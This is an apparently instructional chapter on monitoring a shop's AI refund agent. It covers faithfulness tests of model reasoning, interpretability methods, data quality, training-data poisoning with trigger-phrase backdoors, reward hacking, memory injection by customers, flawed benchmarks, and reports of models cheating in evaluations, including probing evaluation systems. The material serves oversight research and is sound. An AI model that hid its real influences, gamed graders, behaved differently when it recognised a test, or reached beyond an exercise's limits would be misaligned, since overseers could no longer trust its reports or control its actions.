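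The list for an agent's packet leaves out who approved an action and what authority the agent had, so an investigator would have to add both. A customer who wants to contest a refund needs a much shorter document that gives the rule the shop applied, the facts it relied on and the name of someone who can change the decision.

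## The agent's stated reasoning and internal activity as evidence

Suppose a manager asks the refund agent why it paid €120 for the opened headphones, and it replies that there was no fee under the policy. The model writes that reply after the payment, based on whatever is in its context at that point. The reply may be right, but the model might well give the same one if something else had led to the decision, such as a remark by the customer that a colleague had already promised the full price.

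The reasoning that the agent wrote before paying is better evidence, because it was part of the context when the model produced the payment. But it may not have caused the payment. A model computes partly in text, as when it works out a fee line by line, and partly inside its network, which the text doesn't show. The network may have largely determined the €120 amount before the model wrote any justification. The customer's remark could also have shaped both the reasoning and the payment without appearing in either. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the behaviour.

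### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness gives the model a known influence and looks for it in the reasoning.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is a conditional probability:

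F = P(reasoning acknowledges the hint | the hint changed the answer)

The shop could take 200 old requests and add a line saying that someone had promised the customer the full price. If the agent switches to the full price in 40 of them and mentions the promise in 10 of those 40, F is 25%. The other 160 requests don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail in a rationale is not evidence that it is complete. After a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

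Those models are now old, and newer ones vary a great deal. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The share of hints they acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a successor of R1. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A score on one kind of hint is therefore a poor guide to the score on another.

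Stated reasoning is hard to score because it can mention a hint without indicating that the model followed it, and graders disagree about which mentions count as acknowledgment. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are short and nobody had asked the models what had influenced them. Either way, a customer or manager who sees only the agent's reply gets much less information than someone who can read the reasoning.

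Another test is to change the reasoning itself. A researcher could replace "10% of 120 is 12" with "10% of 120 is 20" and let the agent continue. If it then pays €100, it relied on the text. If it still pays €108, it either ignored the text or noticed the mistake, and the result doesn't show which. Lanham and colleagues used this kind of intervention on earlier Claude models and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied substantially from task to task.

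### Incomplete reasoning can still reveal a problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability differs from faithfulness. Suppose the agent's reasoning reads "the customer seems genuine, so I'll skip the eligibility check", when the alleged promise was the real influence. The stated reason is wrong, but it still reveals the skipped check, so a monitor that reads it can stop the payment. Reasoning can also be accurate but omit the fact a monitor needs.

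*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measured this more directly and found that monitors do better with an agent's reasoning than with its actions alone. The leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning usually made them easier to monitor, even though Chen and colleagues had found longer texts less faithful. Both results can be true because a long text can omit the decisive influence and still contain plenty of evidence of a bad action.

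*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that developers can therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model has similar ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning, even though it is incomplete. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. Part of their argument is that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text a language model writes. Within a single token's computation, information passes only upwards from one layer to the next, and a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token. A model with L layers can therefore carry out roughly L steps in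 sequence before it writes anything, and roughly L × T steps if it writes T tokens.

The other part is that training usually rewards only the final result, which puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models writing "Let's hack" or, after a prompt injection, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor with access only to the transfer might classify it as a legitimate payment.

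They distinguish tasks on which a model must reason in text from tasks on which it only tends to. Planning a long and complicated sabotage may require written reasoning, but skipping an eligibility check at the refund desk doesn't. The shop's monitor would therefore rely on the model's habit of writing things down, which is weaker protection than if the task required it. Even when a model must reason in text, the harmful part of its reasoning may not appear there.

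Several developments could also make a model's written reasoning less useful. More training that rewards only results may let the reasoning drift from ordinary language. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good may teach the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. New kinds of model could do long reasoning in numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider those results when deciding which model to train or release.

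Rewarding models for sound reasoning steps as well as correct results, known as process supervision, might make them safer but their reasoning less revealing. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that this could be the right trade-off. It also warns that technical and commercial pressures could stop people from monitoring models by reading their reasoning.

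### What changed in 2026

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by AISI on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are already weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. They had tracked these properties while testing leading models before release. An AISI report published seven months earlier, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), had drawn on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode.

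GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, with no written working, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Both times are estimates, and mathematics problems differ from the work agents usually do. But the result weakens the argument that models must reason in text to do hard tasks, because fewer tasks now require it.

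Recent models can also control the content of their reasoning better when instructed to, though they are less able to sustain this over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The developers' own tests support this. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

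Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model specifically for monitorability improved it, whether or not the model's reasoning had become less informative. Faithfulness also improved. The paper distinguishes reasoning that lacks the relevant information, reasoning that contains it in a form nobody can follow, and clear reasoning that the monitor misjudges. A better monitor can help with misjudgements but can't recover information that the text never contained. It is still unclear whether the gains would survive further training or hold in a model trying to evade its monitor.

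### Reading a model's internal activity

Information missing from the text may still be present in the model's network. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have several ways to interpret these lists. The outputs below are invented examples of what these methods might produce just before the refund agent pays €120.

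| Method | Possible output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Skipping a required step": 0.91 | Responds to something that merely accompanies skipped steps |
| Sparse features | "Refund", "full price" and "promise", each with a strength | Misses part of the activity, or carries the wrong label |
| Translation into text | "A colleague promised the full price, so no fee applies" | Invents a detail or a motive |

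A probe is a small program that looks for one thing. It takes in a list of activations h and puts out a score,

score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ again converts a number into a probability. Engineers obtain the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, such as steps at which an agent did or didn't skip a check. One simple choice of w is the average activation in one group minus the average in the other. If all the skipped checks in the examples involved headphones, though, the probe may have learned to recognise headphones. And an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, so researchers also have to alter that pattern of activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

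Probes need so little computation that they can run at every step, since each score takes little more than multiplying two lists of numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task, and the company's probes detect that signal in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and a signal that accompanies the behaviour does not prove the title's claim that models know when they are reward hacking.

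Sparse features don't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. A program learns a large collection of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Most of the strengths f are zero for any given token, which is what "sparse" means here. Researchers name each pattern, or feature, after examining the texts in which it is strong. In 2024 Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* reported tens of millions of such features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But the names are human guesses, and the explanation omits whatever the sum leaves out. Interpreting a long list of active features also still takes an expert.

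Hopes that such tools would lead to a full explanation of a model have faded. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse features on practical tasks. A talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives as one motivating example Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests, in which a simple difference between activations proved useful.

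Simple methods also need care. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging over many positions in a text. Some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average, and much of the improved version's benefit comes from discarding them. The tool's developers present the work as preliminary.

### Translating activations into text

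A newer method produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a list of activations into a description. The other sees only the description and has to reconstruct the original numbers:

h → text → ĥ

Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction, ĥ, is close to h. This is a substitute for checking the description, since nobody knows the correct one. It is imperfect because training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or even readable. The descriptions still became more informative as training went on.

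Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports what the method found in Claude models before their release. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the method's descriptions of internal activity showed signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. An agent that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave differently in real use, so a developer who read only the written reasoning would have trusted the test too much.

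The method's descriptions also led researchers to the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

Anthropic then tried the method on a model that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motivation, which caused dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, automated auditors with the descriptions identified the motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

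The descriptions can be false. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but can't check an invented motive the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method is also hard to apply to a long run, because each list of activations takes hundreds of tokens to describe. At 300 tokens each, describing one list for every token of a 128,000-token run would take more than 38 million tokens.

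These limits help explain Anthropic's current priorities. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how models work to safety research that could pay off within about 18 months. It concentrates on detecting problems that a model's text doesn't reveal and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including real security incidents. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

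A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't use these methods, because they require access to the network's activations. It has to rely on the provider's checks, the trace and whatever reasoning the provider shows it.

### Do explanations help people judge?

An accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people tell good actions from bad ones. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering law school admission test questions, using an AI assistant about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the assistant than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

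Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more encouraging result in 2023, in five experiments where a simulated AI helped a total of 731 participants solve mazes. Explanations reduced blind reliance when they made the answer much easier to check than to work out. Neither set of experiments involved agents that act over many steps, but the results fit Li and colleagues' finding that security warnings worked when people could easily verify them.

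If an agent at the refund desk says "I reviewed the policy carefully and no fee applies", a colleague will probably feel more confident, but the decision is no better. If the agent says "No fee, according to the 2024 policy", the colleague can check the date and easily see the mistake.

Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models explain themselves through conversation. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model works out what the user already understands and adapts its explanations accordingly. A new employee could ask what a restocking fee is, while an engineer could go straight to the search results. Users can also ask questions that a fixed report wouldn't cover.

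The system being examined is also the one giving the answers. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning may also leave it out of a conversation, and fluent, patient answers could make the incomplete account more convincing. Kim and colleagues concede that conversation sacrifices completeness, and they consider it less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the model may be deceptive. Conversation is also hard to evaluate, because the user's questions are part of the method and a different user would get a different explanation.

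*Monitoring Monitorability* offers some evidence that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving a monitor the reasoning behind its replies, improves monitorability. That doesn't show that a person in the same conversation would judge the agent more accurately.

Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training a separate model on many experiments with the model under examination. A user could ask this separate model whether an agent's reasoning had determined an answer or merely justified one already chosen. It would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that met it, so that the user could check the answer. This is a research plan without results yet, but a developer can already test some of an agent's own answers by replaying the run.

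## Data quality across the life cycle

A refund agent can follow its procedure exactly and still pay the wrong amount if the policy it reads is out of date or the order record is wrong. Engineers usually divide data quality into several dimensions because failures have different causes and remedies.

| Dimension | Meaning | A failure at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The data match the facts | The order record shows €120, but the customer paid €100 after a discount |
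| Completeness | Nothing that the task needs is missing | The policy document leaves out the restocking fee |
| Timeliness | The data are recent enough for the decision | The parcel came back this morning, but the record still has it in transit |
| Consistency | Different sources agree | The website promises 60 days for returns, while the policy allows 30 |
| Representativeness | The data cover the cases the agent will meet, in realistic proportions | The tests involve only electronics, but half the requests are about clothing |
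| Provenance | The data's origin and later changes are on record | Nobody knows who wrote the note "waive the fee for this customer" |

An agent also produces data. It changes order records, saves notes for later runs and leaves traces that developers may use to train its successor. A wrong refund can therefore become an input later, for instance when another run looks it up and follows it as a precedent.

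Suppose later runs retrieve a wrong record m times, and a share r of those runs repeat the error and store the result. Each error then leads to m × r new ones. With five retrievals and r = 0.3, each error produces 1.5 others, and the fourth round adds about five new errors for each original one. If the shop rejects 60% of the wrong records before storing them, each error produces only 0.6 others and the error dies out.

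### Pretraining text

A language model first learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents there to change how the model behaves. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

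The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Leading models have far more than 13 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to them. Gibberish output is easy to measure but of little use to a thief, who would prefer a phrase that makes an agent approve refunds. A related backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean text.

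Ordinary tests miss such a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Only the model's developer can filter the text or retrain the model. A shop that rents the model can still limit the damage with a cap on refunds.

### Demonstrations and rewards

Developers next train the model on demonstrations of good work and in practice environments, such as a simulated shop where a grader rewards correct refunds. Both can teach the model the wrong behavior. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 demonstrations from a collection used to train a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case from the original bug report.

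In reinforcement learning, a grader's mistakes affect every later attempt. If the grader accepts a share p of the attempts, and a share q of those are wrong, the share of attempts that are both accepted and correct is

p(1 − q)

Suppose that during training the share of answers accepted (p) rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong (q) rises from 10% to 50%. The developer sees the reward rise, but accepted correct answers have fallen from 45% to 40% of the total. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports this pattern in a small simulation that started with q at 30%. Both p and q rose, and correctness eventually declined.

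A better grader reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time and the stronger one 92%. Under the weaker grader, rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader reduced this gap, but the panel still rejected some of the work that this grader newly rewarded.

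An agent can also discover a weakness that nobody anticipated. While using the *Gaia2* (2026) test environment for training, its developers found that an agent had learned to put increasingly complicated code into its answers. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the answers, and the model accepted wrong ones. The developers stopped this by checking the style of the answers. They also tested the grader by altering correct solutions in ways that should or should not change the verdict.

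Researchers disagree about whether training preserves a grader's errors or makes them more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that cheating increased when the same exploit worked on more tasks. The effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model, so the model had apparently carried over what it learned on one task to others. A developer with a simulated shop should therefore worry more about a fault in the shared payment tool than about an odd answer key in one case.

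Another way to detect cheating is to plant an opportunity for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known shortcuts into its tasks, so software can flag their use without anyone interpreting the agent's behaviour. This measures how readily an agent takes the planted shortcuts, but the agent may still find others. The environment's developer can repair a faulty grader, but a model that has already learned from it needs further training.

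### Tool descriptions

A tool description can be wrong from the start or become wrong when someone changes the tool's code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 descriptions with their code and found mismatches in 9.93%. The most common fault was overstating what the tool could do. Other descriptions left out side effects, as when a weather lookup tool also stored the user's city and reported the query to an analytics service.

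Shi and colleagues used a language model for the comparison. They asked it once whether the description matched the code and once to look for a mismatch, since a model's answer tends to follow the framing of the question. If the answers conflicted, a further query decided between them. The 9.93% figure still depends on the model's judgement.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a broader standard and found more faults. It counts a description as accurate if it matches the tool's behaviour, and complete if it covers everything the agent needs, including parameters, results, errors and side effects. Of 10,831 servers, 3,449 gave a wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 didn't describe what a tool returned. The researchers also had models choose among servers that did the same job. The models chose a server with a good description 72% of the time, compared with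 20% by chance. A developer can therefore get a server chosen more often by improving only its description, and exaggerating the description may have the same effect.

Many of these faults probably last. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for about three months, in which only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. The shop's engineers can correct the descriptions of their own seven tools. To check an outside tool, they can call it in a test account and compare the records before and after. If its description is wrong, they can give the agent a corrected one while they wait for the supplier to fix it.

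### A policy that changes on Monday

Suppose the shop raises its restocking fee from 10% to 15% for orders placed from Monday onwards. The policy system has the new text, version 8, on Monday morning. But the agent searches an index, which is a separate copy of the documents prepared for similarity search. The shop rebuilds this index every Friday evening. A customer orders headphones for €120 on Monday and asks for a refund on Wednesday. The agent finds version 7, which has the old 10% fee, and calculates a refund of €108 instead of the correct €102.

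The shop could have several checks in place:

| Check on Wednesday | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the index less than seven days old? | Passes, because the last rebuild was on Friday |
| Is the document still within its validity period? | Passes, because nobody had set an end date when the index was built |
| Does the document come from the shop's policy system? | Passes, because it is genuine |
| Does its version match the current one in the policy system? | Fails: version 7 instead of 8 |
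| Does the amount match the eligibility check? | Fails: €108 instead of €102, if the check reads the live rules |

A stricter age limit of one day would have caught the error, but it would also raise an alarm every week the policy didn't change. Comparing versions is better because it detects the change directly and takes only one extra lookup per document. The eligibility check helps only if it doesn't rely on the same index.

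The shop can't delete version 7 on Friday because the old fee still applies to orders placed before Monday. But if the index returns both versions, the agent has to choose between them. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues tested a similar choice in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026). They gave two small models four numbered statements, including the current answer to a question, and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one of the unrelated statements with an outdated answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3.

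The current answers in this test were invented and often contradicted common knowledge, while the outdated ones often agreed with it, so the models may have favoured answers that matched what they had learned in training. This problem is less likely with a shop's fee, but it is still safer to have ordinary software select the version by order date, so that the model sees only one.

Provenance records also help after the mistake. If every trace includes the version the agent read, the shop can list all refunds for new orders that relied on version 7. Fifty such refunds on €120 orders would have cost the shop €300. The agent's engineers can repair the index, but only the people responsible for the policy can determine which terms apply.

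Live records such as orders and payments can go out of date, often within minutes. An agent can catch most of these errors by rereading the record just before paying, unless it reads a cached copy.

### Stored memories

Rebuilding the index on Friday doesn't correct a note that the agent saved on Tuesday, such as "the restocking fee is 10%". *PACMI* (2026) recommends tracking the evidence each memory depends on and preserving the history. If the note links to version 7, the shop's software can flag it as soon as version 8 appears.

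Many changes to data are not explicitly marked. A customer who once gave an address in Seattle may later mention setting up the electricity in a new flat in Portland. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 such changes in long conversations. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. In the simpler cases, it recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked directly. When a question assumed the old fact was still true, it resisted the assumption only 30% of the time.

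Retrieving the new information often wasn't enough. One memory system, LightMem, found it for 77.5% of the direct questions but got more than half of those wrong. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that instead reviews old memories whenever new information arrives. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype scored only 32% to 43% when the model had to act on a change that the question didn't mention.

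Agents can also store their own mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had three agents based on GPT-4o-mini work through long series of tasks, using earlier runs as examples. They compared rules for deciding which new runs to store.

| Runs added to memory | Questions about patient records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
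| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, because the agents tended to copy the most similar earlier run, including its errors. The strictest rule worked best, but it needed correct answers, which a real agent doesn't have. The refund desk could approximate that rule by storing only runs that passed every check and that no customer later disputed.

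Even well-chosen runs can produce bad lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how an error can survive the deletion of the note that contained it. The agent follows a bad rule, the run goes into memory, and a later summary of that run produces the rule again. They propose keeping the runs and their outcomes, writing fresh advice for each task and discarding it afterwards. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, this method succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a memory of stored lessons.

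They also tested their own system with and without discarding the advice. On household tasks, discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7%, but raised the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 92.7% to 96.0%. The evidence that errors reproduce this way is weaker, since it consists of associations between earlier and later lessons.

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. If a customer persuades the agent to save "this account is exempt from fees", the note will look like any other memory in the next run. The shop can record who supplied each claim and refuse to store one about fees unless it comes from the policy system. The shop can find and delete a bad memory itself, unlike a fault in the model's weights, but it should also check the runs that used that memory.

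### Test sets with wrong answers

Errors in a test set distort the evidence people use to decide how far to trust an agent. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four tests of tool use. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | 112 | 9.8% |
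| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 30.5% |

In one task, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without returning either order, but it passed because the expected result was an unchanged database. In another, the agent correctly gave the cost of a user's remaining flights as $708 but failed because the answer key included flights the user was cancelling. On LiveMCPBench, the same set-up scored between 57.9% and 76.8% over 23 runs, partly because a language model wrote new grading criteria each time.

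The simulated tools can be faulty too. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that when an agent changes a patient record in one medical benchmark, it receives a success message but the record stays the same. The benchmark's developers documented this simplification in their paper, but the agent is not told about it, and the grader treats the success message as evidence. An agent that checked the record afterwards would find its change missing and might try again.

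Language models can search for such faults on a much larger scale. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. That figure probably includes false alarms. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently repaired, but only 58.3% of its findings clearly matched one of those repairs. Some of its other findings were real faults the maintainers had missed.

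Experts don't always know the right answer either. Those who reviewed 30 disputed items for *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected test of data processing, agreed with one another only 57.8% of the time on average. The researchers removed the items, which made up 1.2% of the total.

Reviewing a benchmark's tasks before release helps catch faults. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer service test, checked all 580 of its tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correcting. Without such a review, faults can persist for years. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, repaired 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks in the original. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that one review isn't enough, because later work has found faults even in benchmarks that people had verified. Only the maintainers can correct the official version, and scores from before a correction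 can't be compared with scores from after it.

### Cheating in evaluations

Even with a correct answer key, an agent can pass an evaluation without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for this behaviour tried to cheat at least some of the time. The tasks were cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated system. Models were allowed to hack, but only within set limits. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

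One exercise was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by writing a program and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it shows how a faulty task can lead to behaviour that a sound one might not.

AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the traces. This monitor can miss cases, so the counts are minimums. When asked, the models didn't consistently report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

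AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a result. It knows of no successful cheating in its published figures, though some may have escaped both checks. The review takes time, and a test can become unusable, as AISI says largely happened to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A task that an agent could cheat on may still measure real ability if agents rarely cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability* found a way to pass with a wrong solution in 23 of 100 tasks from the coding test SWE-bench Pro V2 and 9 of 112 from DeepSWE, another coding test. However, only 12 of the 1,344 published DeepSWE passes it checked had wrong solutions. Training on such tasks would probably make cheating more common, because it would reward models that found a way to cheat.

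### Traces as training data

Companies can use an agent's successful runs as demonstrations to train the next model. This costs little, and the examples come from real work. But a model trained on traces from the week of the fee change would learn to deduct 10%, and runs with undetected errors would look like successes.

Selecting which runs to train on can also distort the data. If 300 of every 1,000 requests should go to a colleague, and the developer keeps only the runs that ended in a refund, the training data contains no escalations. The new model may then try to settle cases that its predecessor correctly escalated. The developer can avoid this by sampling from every kind of outcome, checking each run against the tool records and the policy in force that day, and holding back some human-checked cases for testing.

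Traces contain text from customers, so they are also a route for poisoning the training data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The attacker in that experiment supplied both the requests and the answers, which is more control than a customer has. But a customer who tricks the agent into a bad refund has in effect supplied both, and they will enter the training data unless someone removes that run first.

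### How much of a trace to keep

A full trace of the headphone refund may contain the customer's name, address, order history and complaint, along with a photo showing part of their home. Developers have good reasons to keep all of it. They can't replay a run without its context, and silent errors may come to light only months later. Al-Refai and colleagues consider records of memory updates, human overrides and the policy versions in force necessary for assigning responsibility.

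But every stored copy can leak, and staff may use it for purposes the customer never expected. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose requires. "We might need it for debugging" could justify keeping anything forever, so the shop has to give a more specific purpose for each part of the trace.

| Part of the trace | How long to keep it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, amount, document versions, checks and approvals | As long as someone can dispute the refund | Finding and correcting affected refunds |
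| Messages, images and the model's reasoning | Perhaps 90 days, or longer for an open dispute | Replaying and diagnosing a run |
| Passwords and full card numbers | Never record them | None |

The shop could use the short record to find everyone affected by the fee change without any customer messages, but the record would not show that the agent had waived the fee because of a customer's remark. If the shop discovered this fault after 90 days, it would know which refunds were wrong but could no longer explain them. Keeping a small random sample for longer would help it estimate how common such faults are, but would somewhat reduce those customers' privacy.

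This division is better than keeping every full trace indefinitely, provided the shop looks for faults within the 90 days. The shop can also replace names with codes, although a complaint about a wedding present delivered late to a certain street may still identify the customer.

Deletion seems to conflict with the hash chains that protect a log from tampering, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by hashing each text separately with a random number and building the chain from the results:

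cᵢ = H(textᵢ, rᵢ)

hᵢ = H(cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

It can later delete the text and the random number rᵢ but keep cᵢ, so an investigator can still verify the chain. If cᵢ were computed without the random number, someone could guess a short text, such as a name, and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

Deleting the trace doesn't delete copies of its contents elsewhere. The agent may have saved a note about the customer, and a developer may have added the run to a training set. The shop needs a record of where each trace's contents went so it can find those copies. Deleting the run from the training set doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, so the shop has to decide before training which customers' data it may use.

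## Monitoring from first test to retirement

A refund agent that works well in March can fail in June because the model, a tool, the customers or the shop's rules have changed, so the shop has to keep checking it for as long as it runs. A monitor is anything that checks the agent's behaviour and raises alerts, such as a rule, a statistical test, a model or a person. Alerts are useful only if someone is assigned to respond to them, so the shop should decide in advance what to measure, which results require action and who will act.

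| Stage | What the shop measures | What triggers action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline tests | Right outcome and right procedure on old requests | Any payment without authorisation | Engineers repair the agent and test it on new requests |
| Limited release | Agreement with what a colleague would have paid | A wrong amount | The refund manager keeps the release small |
| Live operation | Broken rules, drift, flagged runs, errors in a random sample | An unchecked payment, or a rate outside its limits | The engineer on call, who can stop payments alone |
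| Model or tool update | Failures of the old and new versions on the same requests | More new failures than chance would explain | The engineer in charge of the release keeps the old version |
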